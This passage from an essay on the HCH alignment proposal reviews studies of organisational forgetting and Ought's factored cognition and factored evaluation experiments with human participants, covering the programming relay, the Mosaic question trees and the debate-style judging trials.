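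With λ = 0, the firm would start each month knowing only what it had learned the month before, and it would know nothing after one idle month. The formula then gives an infinite cost, which can't be right, because a welder who has never worked on a ship can still weld. A better version splits K into K₀, the knowledge people bring with them, and E, the experience they gain on the job. Every HCH node starts with E at zero, but its K₀ is everything the person knew before he was copied.

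The node's loss depends on how large E would have been relative to K₀. Suppose long practice would have brought E to 100. If K₀ is 1,000, going without that practice raises the cost by only 3%. If K₀ is 10, the cost more than doubles. Copies of an experienced accountant doing an ordinary audit are probably close to the first case. Yudkowsky's people, who know arithmetic and need calculus, are closer to the second, but the formula may not apply to them because it describes how costs fall at a firm that can already make its product.

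A falling cost doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. The engineer Theodore Wright showed in 1936 that the cost of an airframe declined as a manufacturer built more of them. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call this result a learning curve. A manufacturer that has built many aircraft may also have bought better machines and found better suppliers. Similarly, when costs rise, the workers may have forgotten something, or the parts may have come late.

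### Liberty ships

American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships during the Second World War. These were cargo vessels of a standard design, and many yards built them at once, so researchers can compare yards that started at different times and worked at different speeds.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that the yards lost knowledge quickly, and that total past output greatly overstated how much they retained. They estimated the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard would retain 3% to 14% of its knowledge after an idle year.

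The same study found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had. But once a yard was running, it gained little from what other yards were learning. A new yard could apparently take over a good deal of existing knowledge when it opened. This is mildly encouraging for HCH, because before the copying starts, the person to be copied could also study what others have learned.

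The yards were hurrying to replace ships lost in the war, so the estimate of forgetting comes mostly from months in which output rose or fell. The figures for an idle year are extrapolations. If hours per ship depend more on last month's output than on output a year ago, the difference counts as forgetting in the model. But other disruptions lasting a month or two can produce the same pattern. For example, a yard that switches to a different type of ship will build fewer ships and spend more hours on each, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

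Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives to control for changes in what each yard was building. He also tried other forms of the learning curve. He found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier work had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, draws a less drastic conclusion from the same research. In a passage that *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes, he gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in about a year. Only the top of that range implies so large a loss, since at 3% a month the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year. Estimates from the most famous case of organizational forgetting therefore range from nearly complete loss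 within a year to no loss at all, depending on the data and the controls.

### The Lockheed TriStar

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied a much larger swing in production, that of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250. Demand collapsed in the mid-1970s, and deliveries fell from about 40 a year to eight in 1978 before recovering. The labour needed for each plane had been falling but then rose. An ordinary learning curve can't explain the rise, because it predicts labour from the total number of planes built, which never goes down.

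Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. Layoffs are a plausible cause of the loss, because a plant that cuts jobs loses some experienced workers and moves others to tasks they haven't done before. Lockheed also introduced a new version of the plane during these years, and Benkard found that experience with the original helped only partly with the new one. He allowed for this in his estimates, but forgetting is hard to separate from a change in the work.

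Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that simpler explanations fit the record at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, analysing the costs of its MD-80 airliner, and knew what went wrong on an assembly line. Parts ran short, for instance, and airlines with grounded planes sometimes demanded spares, which the manufacturer took from planes it was still building.

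According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, the researchers first looked at strikes. During a strike, the usual workers are away and may get rusty, while supervisors and managers stay and fill in on the line. The workers' own forgetting can therefore explain only part of a large cost increase after a strike. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. The researchers then built a model that included strikes, missing parts and grounded aircraft. It closely matched the MD-80's costs, including a rise when the company increased production to meet new orders, so organizational forgetting wasn't needed to explain them. For the TriStar, the researchers had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, which makes that part of their case weaker. They still concluded that forgetting mattered less than Benkard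 had thought, but did not claim it was absent.

The strikes are weak evidence about HCH because the managers never left and the workers came back. In HCH, the whole workforce, including the managers, disappears after every question.

| Study | Product | Estimated loss per month | Knowledge left after an idle year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 15% to 25% | 3% to 14% |
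| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | Liberty ships | 3% to 6% | 48% to 69% |
| Thompson, in his own summary | Liberty ships | Possibly zero | Possibly all of it |
| Benkard | TriStar | About 4% | 61% |
| Kleiner and colleagues | MD-80 and TriStar | Small; no single rate | No figure |

For each product, the later work used fuller data and found less forgetting than the earlier work. A firm that slows down for a year probably keeps most of what it knew, as long as many of its people and all of its files remain.

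### When people leave

A firm can lose experience because people leave, or because those who stay get out of practice. David and Brachet, in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two in records of ambulance companies and their staff. Both contributed to forgetting, but turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. A node in HCH isn't around long enough to get out of practice, but it leaves completely, so HCH loses experience only through turnover, which did more damage in the ambulance companies. Each departure should do less damage in HCH, though, because the next node starts out just as able as the last one did, while an ambulance company may have to replace a veteran with a novice.

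Turnover can do harm even when a firm has divided work into small, standard steps. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (2022), Ken Moon, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues tracked almost 50 million mobile devices over four years, from the assembly line to use by their owners. Many workers quit just after payday, and devices made in those weeks later failed 10.2% more often than devices made just before payday, when few workers quit. The comparison is useful because payday comes regardless of how well the factory is running. But other things may also change at payday, such as the attention of workers who are thinking about leaving. New factory workers also need time to get up to speed, while copies in an HCH tree would not.

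Other firms have kept what they learned outside their workers' heads. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), examined a car plant at the start of a production year. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks. The plant then added a second shift. Its workers had not been there for those eight weeks, but their cars had about as few defects as the first shift's. The improvements had become part of the plant's equipment and procedures. When a worker found that a door was hard to fit, for example, the plant could change the tool or the instructions so that the next worker would not have the problem.

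Strong HCH could do something similar by storing instructions behind pointers, at least until the root replies. But a plant can also learn over thousands of cars that a change worked, while the question HCH is answering usually comes only once.

Some improvements wear off even after a firm has deliberately tried to secure them. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 quality projects at 295 firms that supplied parts to a car manufacturer, and found that forgetting reduced the gains. So although the car plant kept what its first shift learned, other firms may not be able to do the same over years.

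### Surgeons and inventors

Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania often worked for more than one hospital at a time, sometimes operating at several in the same week. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano used records of 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. They compared patients' deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients had been, with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done at the same hospital and at others.

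A surgeon's patients did better when the surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If the benefit of practice came entirely from the surgeon's own memory and skill, practice anywhere should have helped. Some of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the particular nurses, anaesthetists, equipment and habits of a hospital.

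Surgeons may bring more patients to hospitals where things are already going well, which would produce some of the same pattern, although the study compared results with earlier operations to reduce this problem. The results also don't show whether the benefit came from knowing colleagues or from knowing the building and its machines. This matters for HCH because copies would lack only the second kind of knowledge, such as the quirks of a data set or a piece of software that the tree is using.

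Deaths allow a cleaner test because people rarely choose when they die. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell linked American patents to tax records in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) and identified inventors who had died early. They compared these inventors' co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it.

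Jaravel and colleagues found that losing a talented colleague mostly hurt people who had worked closely with that person. Neither a wider effect on everyone around the person nor disruption to the whole firm explained most of the harm. Much of a partnership's value had grown with experience, so an inventor who loses a partner of ten years can't replace them by hiring someone equally clever.

Such partners build up, among other things, an understanding of how the other thinks, which two copies have from the start. The copies don't have ten years of shared failures or a common sense of which ideas are worth another try. The 15% figure therefore combines the effects of losing something HCH has and something it lacks, and the study gives no way to separate them. Losing a long partnership made the survivors less productive but did not stop them from inventing, though they kept their own memories,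 which nodes do not.

### Knowledge that the documents didn't carry

When factories and hospitals lose experience, work takes more hours or results get worse. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories to examine whether a whole field could lose the ability to do its work. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs, but the programs were approximations, so the designers used judgement to decide when to believe them. They had learned that judgement over years of working with older designers and comparing their predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if testing stopped and no new generation learned the work, some of this knowledge would die with the designers, and a later generation would have to reinvent parts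 of it.

They also studied how the bomb spread. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists still took about four years to build a close copy, which they exploded in August 1949. Los Alamos had opened in 1943 and tested its first bomb little more than two years later, without a design to copy. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but did not test a bomb until 1952.

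The documents left out less than these delays suggest. Both countries first had to build reactors to make plutonium for the bomb, and no description of the bomb could have sped that up much. The designers who said their judgement was irreplaceable also had an interest in saying so, as the United States was giving up nuclear tests and their laboratories faced an uncertain future. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check their claims.

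An experiment from the 1960s supports the opposite view, that documents can replace contact with experts. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from published material. After about three person-years of work, they produced a design for a plutonium bomb that the laboratory considered credible. Their prior knowledge and a good library were enough to produce the design, although they never had to build the bomb. But each of them had months to become familiar with the problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people with a day each could have done the same.

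A later case from the same industry involved a gap in knowledge that no interview could have filled. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its W76 warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons programme had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew the process had left. Staff rebuilt the process from those records, but the product wasn't right. According to an account from Los Alamos, they eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

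Nobody at the old plant had this knowledge, even tacitly in Polanyi's sense. The plant made good Fogbank because it kept using the same materials in the same way. This fits well with Nelson and Winter's idea that firms remember by doing. The routine worked for reasons no one in the firm understood, and it stopped working when the firm interrupted it. An HCH tree can't have such routines, because everything it passes on has to go through someone's mind or a document. It therefore can't succeed by accident for thirty years, or lose a recipe by interrupting a routine that no one understood.

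### When forgetting helps

*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that forgetting can help firms as well as harm them. The best-known theoretical argument for the benefits is James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which used a computer simulation to show how some turnover can leave a firm knowing more.

In March's model, reality consists of 30 facts, each of which is either +1 or −1. Fifty people each have a belief about every fact: +1, −1 or 0, which means no opinion. The firm also has an official view of each fact, which March calls the organizational code, and it starts with no opinion on anything. Two things then happen in every period:

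- People replace their own beliefs with the official ones, with a certain probability. This is how the firm socialises its staff.
- The official view moves towards the majority opinion of those people who currently know more about reality than the code does. If those who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p sets how readily the firm learns. With p at 0.5 and a majority of three, the chance is 87.5%.

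The firm learns from its staff while the staff learn from the firm. If people adopt the official view too quickly, the few who were right about some fact abandon their belief before the firm has learned it from them. Soon everyone agrees, the firm has no one left to learn from, and its remaining mistakes become permanent.

March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. When the firm socialised its staff quickly, a modest rate of turnover made the official view more accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where everyone else was wrong. In another version, reality changed slowly. Without turnover, the official view became increasingly outdated, because everyone agreed with it and no one held a different belief that could change it.

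HCH gets almost none of this benefit. Newcomers helped March's firm because they disagreed with one another, whereas every fresh node starts with the same beliefs. Turnover also helped only because the firm's code, its official view, kept what the newcomers contributed. If the firm had erased the code each time it replaced someone, each newcomer's correct belief would have been lost when he left.

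HCH might still benefit from forgetting when a mistake comes from earlier work on the problem. A mathematician who has spent a week on a false lead may be unable to think beyond it, while a fresh copy of her hasn't started following it. A parent can also create some of the variety that copies lack by asking one node to assume that a conjecture is true and another to assume that it is false. But the parent then has to think of the alternatives and put them in the instructions.

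### Whether firms are evidence about HCH

Wei Dai has questioned whether evidence from human organisations applies to HCH. He was responding to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had argued that groups of people are bad at solving problems by dividing them up, and that HCH would inherit their difficulties. Wei Dai pointed to two differences. People in real institutions have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, while the members of an HCH tree all want the same thing. Real people are also expensive, so institutions must economise on them. He asked whether coordination would still be scarce if a firm could add coordinators for free.

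Wentworth thought neither difference was central. He argued that most institutions spend far less than half their budgets on coordinators. If more coordination would solve their problems, they should be hiring many more coordinators. Since they aren't, extra coordinators probably bring rapidly diminishing returns. But he acknowledged that managers do the hiring, and they may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence. He also gave some weight to Wei Dai's point about cost, since he agreed that very good coordinators are extremely expensive.

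Their sharper disagreement was about interests. Wei Dai had studied the economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient, and found that they all assume people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models vanish. Even the existence of large firms becomes hard to explain, since independent contractors who shared a goal could deal with one another as needed.

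Wentworth had read the same literature and concluded that the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, because people claim credit they haven't earned. Wentworth thought the lack of information was at least as important. A factory, for example, can learn how scarce steel is from its price, and it would need to know that even if everyone in the economy had the same goal.

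Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, so they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everyone could do as they liked, add up their own risk and pay the house. The system relied on residents to report honestly, but it still saved a great deal of argument because each person could see, in dollars, what an outing cost the others.

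Wei Dai accepted that information of this kind is hard to obtain, but argued that HCH has, in theory, unlimited free labour with which to obtain it, and that no one in it has a reason to distort the price. He was sceptical of HCH on other grounds and thought only that Wentworth had been too confident. He still asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour should not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

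Wentworth cited as evidence the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. Almost everyone seemed to want the company to succeed and few tried to manipulate who got credit, but the companies still had many coordination problems. He added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without selfish intent, and that copies of a person would have the same reflex. When someone proposed spending 90% or 99% of the tree's labour on designing incentives, checking work and training nodes to reason well, he replied that HCH would have to do that work itself, and that the work might be as hard as the alignment problem.

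His start-ups show that broadly shared goals aren't enough, but their members could misunderstand one another in ways that copies of one person would not. The start-ups also had memory. Their members could find out months later that a plan had failed, work out why, and assign the next project differently. HCH can assign credit within a question, as when a parent compares two answers and trusts one, but this doesn't improve how it divides the next question.

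Wei Dai's point about different interests weakens the field studies of forgetting less than it weakens Wentworth's general case. Some employees do keep what they know to themselves, perhaps to make themselves harder to replace, and copies would have no reason to do that. But self-interest doesn't explain why a welder gets slower after a year away, and nobody hid the importance of the impurity in Fogbank.

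His point about free labour matters more. Most of the production studies measure forgetting as extra hours, and a tree with millions of years of labour has hours to spare. Even if experience had halved Lockheed's cost per plane, a tree without it could make up the difference by working twice as long, provided that the extra work can be split among more nodes. Free labour can't make up for experience that has to build up in one person before the work can start. We can learn little from shipyards and aircraft plants about how often work requires such experience, because their workers could always build the next ship or plane, only more slowly. The weapons designers claimed that their own work required it, but the physicists at Livermore got a long way without the designers' experience, given months to read and think.

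## Ought's experiments with people who had ten minutes or one step

In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran experiments to find out whether schemes like HCH could work. Some volunteers had ten minutes each, some had 90 seconds, and some saw only one step of an argument, whereas the physicists at Livermore had months. The experiments therefore test the effect of a short working life more directly than any study of shipyards does.

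### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means solving a thinking task by splitting it into parts that people can do without knowing the whole. Ought's factored cognition hypothesis, loosely stated, is that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly dividing them into sub-tasks that are self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original.

The requirement that sub-tasks be "self-contained" is the demanding one. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen it should be able to do each sub-task, perhaps without knowing that it involves physics. Few real teams work like this; engineers who design the steering for an electric car, for example, know that they are working on a car.

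Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a tree like HCH's, in which each person has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies. One level of copies adds about 25 hours of labour, and a second adds about 2,500, more than a working year. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree still could not do as it gained levels.

The hypothesis concerns only what such a group can work out. A tree could confirm it and still be unsafe.

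Ought (2018) reports moving from theory to software that spring. It published its taxonomy of possible designs in March and then built two prototypes, one of which, Mosaic, became its main tool for experiments. But Ought's simplest experiment didn't use a tree.

### A relay for programmers

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had been reading Christiano's blog and thought its ideas would make a good game. In the game, a game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email the second player should receive. Each new player does the same for the next until someone solves the problem.

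Shlegeris's example was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. The smallest with exactly three is 41063625, or 345³, whose digits also make 384³ and 405³. He didn't know how to solve the five-cube problem and doubted he would get far in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident he could solve it in five hours.

Shlegeris suggested connecting the players with a list of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who thinks of three approaches could add a task to investigate and summarize each one, then a task to read the summaries and pursue the most promising approach. He wanted to know how much slower such a team would be than one person, and how this depended on the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns seemed much easier than ten-minute ones. He expected the relay to take less than twice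 as long as one person on the visible parts of a web application, where the next step is usually obvious. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns without translation tools.

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that the relay would need more than 50 times as long as he would to solve the cubes problem. That meant over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players at ten minutes each. His intuition was that they would never solve it unless one of them could do so alone in under ten minutes. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him.

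### What 48 hours of relay produced

Ben Goldhaber ran the game at Ought from September to November 2018, using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. (For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.)

The first player received only the problem. Players wrote notes in a shared Google document and code in a shared editor, and after ten minutes the next player took over both. The chain ended when somebody computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and Ought expected the relay to be substantially slower.

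The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The programmers worked 48 hours in total, and a few of them did much of the work. An earlier count by Ought is slightly lower, with 98 people, 281 turns and about 47 hours.

Ought published the relay times for ten of the problems beside estimates of how long one player would have taken:

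| Problems | Relay time | Estimated time for one player | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved | 1,230 minutes | 255 minutes | More than 4.8 |

The first ratio makes the relay look better than it was, because it leaves out every chain that failed. The second is a lower bound, since those six chains would have needed more time to finish. The other 30 problems received about 23 hours in total, or fewer than five turns each on average, so many of them had little chance of being solved.

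Ought estimated that one person working alone would have needed about 43 minutes for each unsolved problem, not much more than the 35 for each solved one. But the relay programmers together spent an average of 205 minutes on each unsolved problem and 60 on each solved one. The two groups of problems may have differed in how easily a stranger could pick up the work, or a strong programmer may have taken a turn at the right moment.

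These figures also give a rough idea of *r*, the time a newcomer needs to catch up before doing anything useful. If catching up was the only thing that slowed the relay down, then 141 of the 240 minutes on the solved problems were useful, and players spent about four minutes of each turn catching up. On the unsolved problems, they would have spent about eight minutes or more, leaving at most about two for new work. The real *r* was probably lower, because players also lost time to mistakes and some weren't good enough at the puzzles. But in a ten-minute turn, a few extra minutes of reading can use up most of the time left for new work.

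### Why Ought drew no firm conclusion

Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person at Project Euler problems. It had no control group working alone, so the solo times were estimates. Players varied greatly in skill, and Ought noted that some couldn't have solved the problems even with unlimited time. This makes it hard to attribute a failure to splitting up the work. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

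To do well, players also had to make a small contribution that left the next player in a better position, rather than try to make as much progress as possible in their own ten minutes. According to Ought, people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. Shah thought, though without much confidence, that the players would have done significantly better if they had designed a procedure together in advance.

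Ought responded by moving to small, lasting teams, whose members could get to know one another and improve their methods from one problem to the next. This gave the participants some of the memory that a firm has. HCH could also benefit from such practice if the person did it before being copied, but Ought hadn't yet found out how good a practised team could become.

### How players used up their ten minutes

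One participant compared the relay to dropping a problem and returning to it later without proper notes on what to try next. On some problems, this player quickly understood the task and could follow the solution so far. On others, they opened a ten-page document that described everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to rephrase them.

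Longer notes save later players from repeating failed attempts, but they take longer to read. The notes on the problem Prime Triples Geometric Sequence became so messy that several players spent their turns tidying them and writing down next steps. Players in the early rounds began labelling their contributions with square brackets and striking through abandoned ideas so that others could see what to skip. In at least one document, players also agreed to spend some turns entirely on organising information. The organised notes resemble the reference texts that an HCH tree could write for its own newcomers, but in a relay of ten-minute turns, writing each such text takes up a turn.

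The participant made the most progress when there was a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. One puzzle about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Shlegeris's cubes problem similarly needs a way to check whether numbers are rearrangements of each other. They are if their digits are the same when sorted, and the digits of all three cubes in his example sort to 01234566. Someone who has never heard of the problem can write a function that sorts a number's digits, but it is harder to delegate working out that such a function would help.

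Players quickly built on one another's work in a puzzle called Prize Strings and found the answer in three attempts. The puzzle asks how many 30-day attendance records would win a pupil a prize, if the pupil may be late at most once and never absent three days in a row. One method goes through the days in order and tracks only whether the pupil has already been late and how many days in a row the pupil has just missed. That leaves six possible situations, which a player can explain in a line or two. Real research problems may have no such short summary, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's challenge suspected in a remark about "wide" state.

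Two other chains came close to a solution. Seven people made significant progress on the mathematics of Empty Chairs but didn't finish it, and after 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the players had an answer that was off by 0.00000001. Neither is counted among the four solved problems, so that total understates how much the players worked out.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. Players had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought the problem's size made it hard for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

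A small test would probably have exposed the program's failure to record the first digit. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and its 9 appears only at the start, so a program with this bug should find no ten-digit numbers. Ought listed testing parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed helpful, along with planning for the next player and keeping a task list that shows which tasks are ready to start. A passed test reduces *r* because a newcomer can trust earlier work without reading it.

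### The relay kept the document, and HCH hides it

In its taxonomy, Ought separates designs in which people take turns from designs in which they delegate. A relay of three workers on a task x has the form

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Each H is a person with a short turn. The number shows how many turns remain, and the last item is the previous person's partial answer. The innermost person goes first and has no partial answer to build on. Everyone in the chain sees x, the whole task.

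Ought's programmers passed on a complete record of their work but not their memory of it, which helped only if they came back to the same problem. An HCH node keeps its working context while it waits for answers, but it is given only its parent's question and can't see other workers' notes.

Players in the relay often had too much to read. Workers in a tree avoid this problem, but whoever writes a question has to foresee everything the person answering it will need. The relay therefore tested whether notes can replace a worker's memory of the task, not whether people can manage without knowing what the task is. Poor relay results could make a tree seem either worse or better than it is.

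Ought's design note *Networks of Workspaces* says that recursive question-answering without persistence is challenging "in my experience". It favours keeping workspaces open, so that no single person bears so much responsibility. But it says there is little use in returning to the same worker with follow-up questions, since a person with so little time can't build up much internal state. On this view, a tree can do without its workers' memories but needs lasting records. The note doesn't report any measurements to support this.

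### Trees of questions in Mosaic

Mosaic was a web application in which people answered a question by asking other participants sub-questions. Each participant saw one workspace, containing a question and the answers to any sub-questions so far. A scheduler assigned participants to workspaces and made sure sub-questions got answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Ought had first tried a human manager for this, but the job was harder than expected.

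In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, drawn from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question, while the groups needed at least one to two hours, which is at least six times as long. The sessions ended before the groups finished most of the questions, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

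The sessions also led Ought to prefer limiting how much text a worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way, over limiting time. A 90-second limit did force people to split the work, but it made them frantic and may have made the problems harder than necessary. The distinction matters for HCH because a node with little text and plenty of time can still think hard about that text. Poor results under a 90-second limit may come partly from haste.

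The participants built on earlier sessions by discussing strategy in a chat and adding to a shared document of methods. They still hadn't settled basic conventions, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a sub-question or return what they couldn't use well. Ought hesitated to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the group could learn to solve these questions reliably, but thought the experiments probably hadn't yet tested the hardest part of the hypothesis.

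Because complete trees took so long, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit who directly answered the sub-questions Ought expected to learn least from. For instance, if everyone agrees that people can split a multiplication into smaller ones, there is no need to have ten of them do it. The other participants could then spend their time on the branches where splitting might fail.

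An oracle makes an experiment less work to run, but also weakens a positive result. Someone has to judge in advance which branches would have worked, and may be wrong. An oracle who has read the whole text may also tailor an answer to the larger question, which a worker who saw only the sub-question could not do. A failure in a tree with oracles is more informative, because the group failed despite help that an HCH tree wouldn't have.

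### From finding answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to evaluate answers from experts. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would decide which of two proposed answers was better. Ought called the earlier approach factored generation and the new one factored evaluation.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their abilities by splitting up the work. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku puzzle. Evaluation also provides a reward for training a model, because it can rank any two answers, while an example of good work can't be used to measure how bad a different attempt is. Ought had also found that producing an answer to any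 interesting question took an extremely large tree. Its experiments already used oracles to summarise most branches and opponents to pick the branches most likely to fail, which made them close to factored evaluation.

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole text. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to make the judge accept a false one. The judge could ask them up to six further questions. The experts gave competing answers to each, and a different judge chose between them using the same method. Neither expert could misquote the text, so a judge at the lowest level could eventually decide by reading quotations.

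Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, demonstrated the method in a 2019 talk about Project Habakkuk, a British Second World War plan to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. A judge who knows nothing about the project asks whether it could have worked. One expert says it had fundamental problems, and the other blames opposition from military commanders. Further questions bring up the television programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters had built a pykrete boat. This seems to show that the plan was feasible, but another judge asks whether the presenters thought it would work at full size. The experts offer two quotations, one of which says that the presenters doubted it. That judge can settle the point without knowing anything about the wartime project.

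Only the judges in this design lack context. The experts have read everything and remember it throughout, so the tree doesn't have to discover anything itself. The experiments therefore test whether people who see very little can supervise someone who knows much more, which a tree would need to do to oversee a more capable AI system. They are a poor test of whether one-day people could invent calculus.

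By October 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week in total. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. One tree ran for more than two months and grew to 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, without reaching a decision. In response, Ought let the two experts agree on a single path through the questions and concede the rest. Ought also concluded that several people should do each sub-task and vote, because even skilled participants sometimes misread a text.

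Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies for asking questions just by trying to win. The players found some interesting tactics, but many worked only under that game's rules or with music reviews. Ought came to think that a few people needed to spend "concentrated time" on strategies, rather than occasional time. So although the judges could work briefly, Ought expected to need people who worked for longer to invent a good way of dividing the work. If a new kind of problem required a new strategy, HCH nodes would have to invent one within *t*.

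### One step of an argument about a film

For its last experiment of this kind, Ought simplified the task by having its own staff write complete arguments in advance, so each judge only had to check one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with a probability of at least 90% either way (Ought, 2020). One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with a few narrower claims, and supported each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert chose other quotations as rebuttals.

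Some judges saw the main claim, the narrower claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the narrower ones were true. Others saw a single narrower claim with its quotations and rebuttals. Nobody who judged a step saw the whole review. The procedure accepted an argument only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. If four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. Ought could choose which percentile to use and how high its value had to be for a step to pass. A low percentile lets the most sceptical judges decide.

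The main analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in all. Ought compared the full arguments with two simpler versions. In one, judges saw only the main claim, and in the other they saw the claim with quotations directly supporting and opposing it. (The results for the simpler versions include two further reviews.)

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
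|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

When the judges saw only the claims, they couldn't tell true from false. When asked to guess, they were right about 20 of the 51. Judges who saw only a fragment of a longer argument could catch some bad arguments, and they found more weak steps in arguments for false claims. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step whose 25th percentile was below 25%, compared with one of the 24 for true claims.

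The percentages in the table are too favourable because Ought chose the percentile and pass mark for each row after seeing the data. The first row shows how much this helps, since judges with no evidence still reached 55%. With a more ordinary setting of the 25th percentile and a 50% pass mark, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It judged 28 of the 49 claims correctly, only three more than if it had rejected them all, and Ought called the method brittle.

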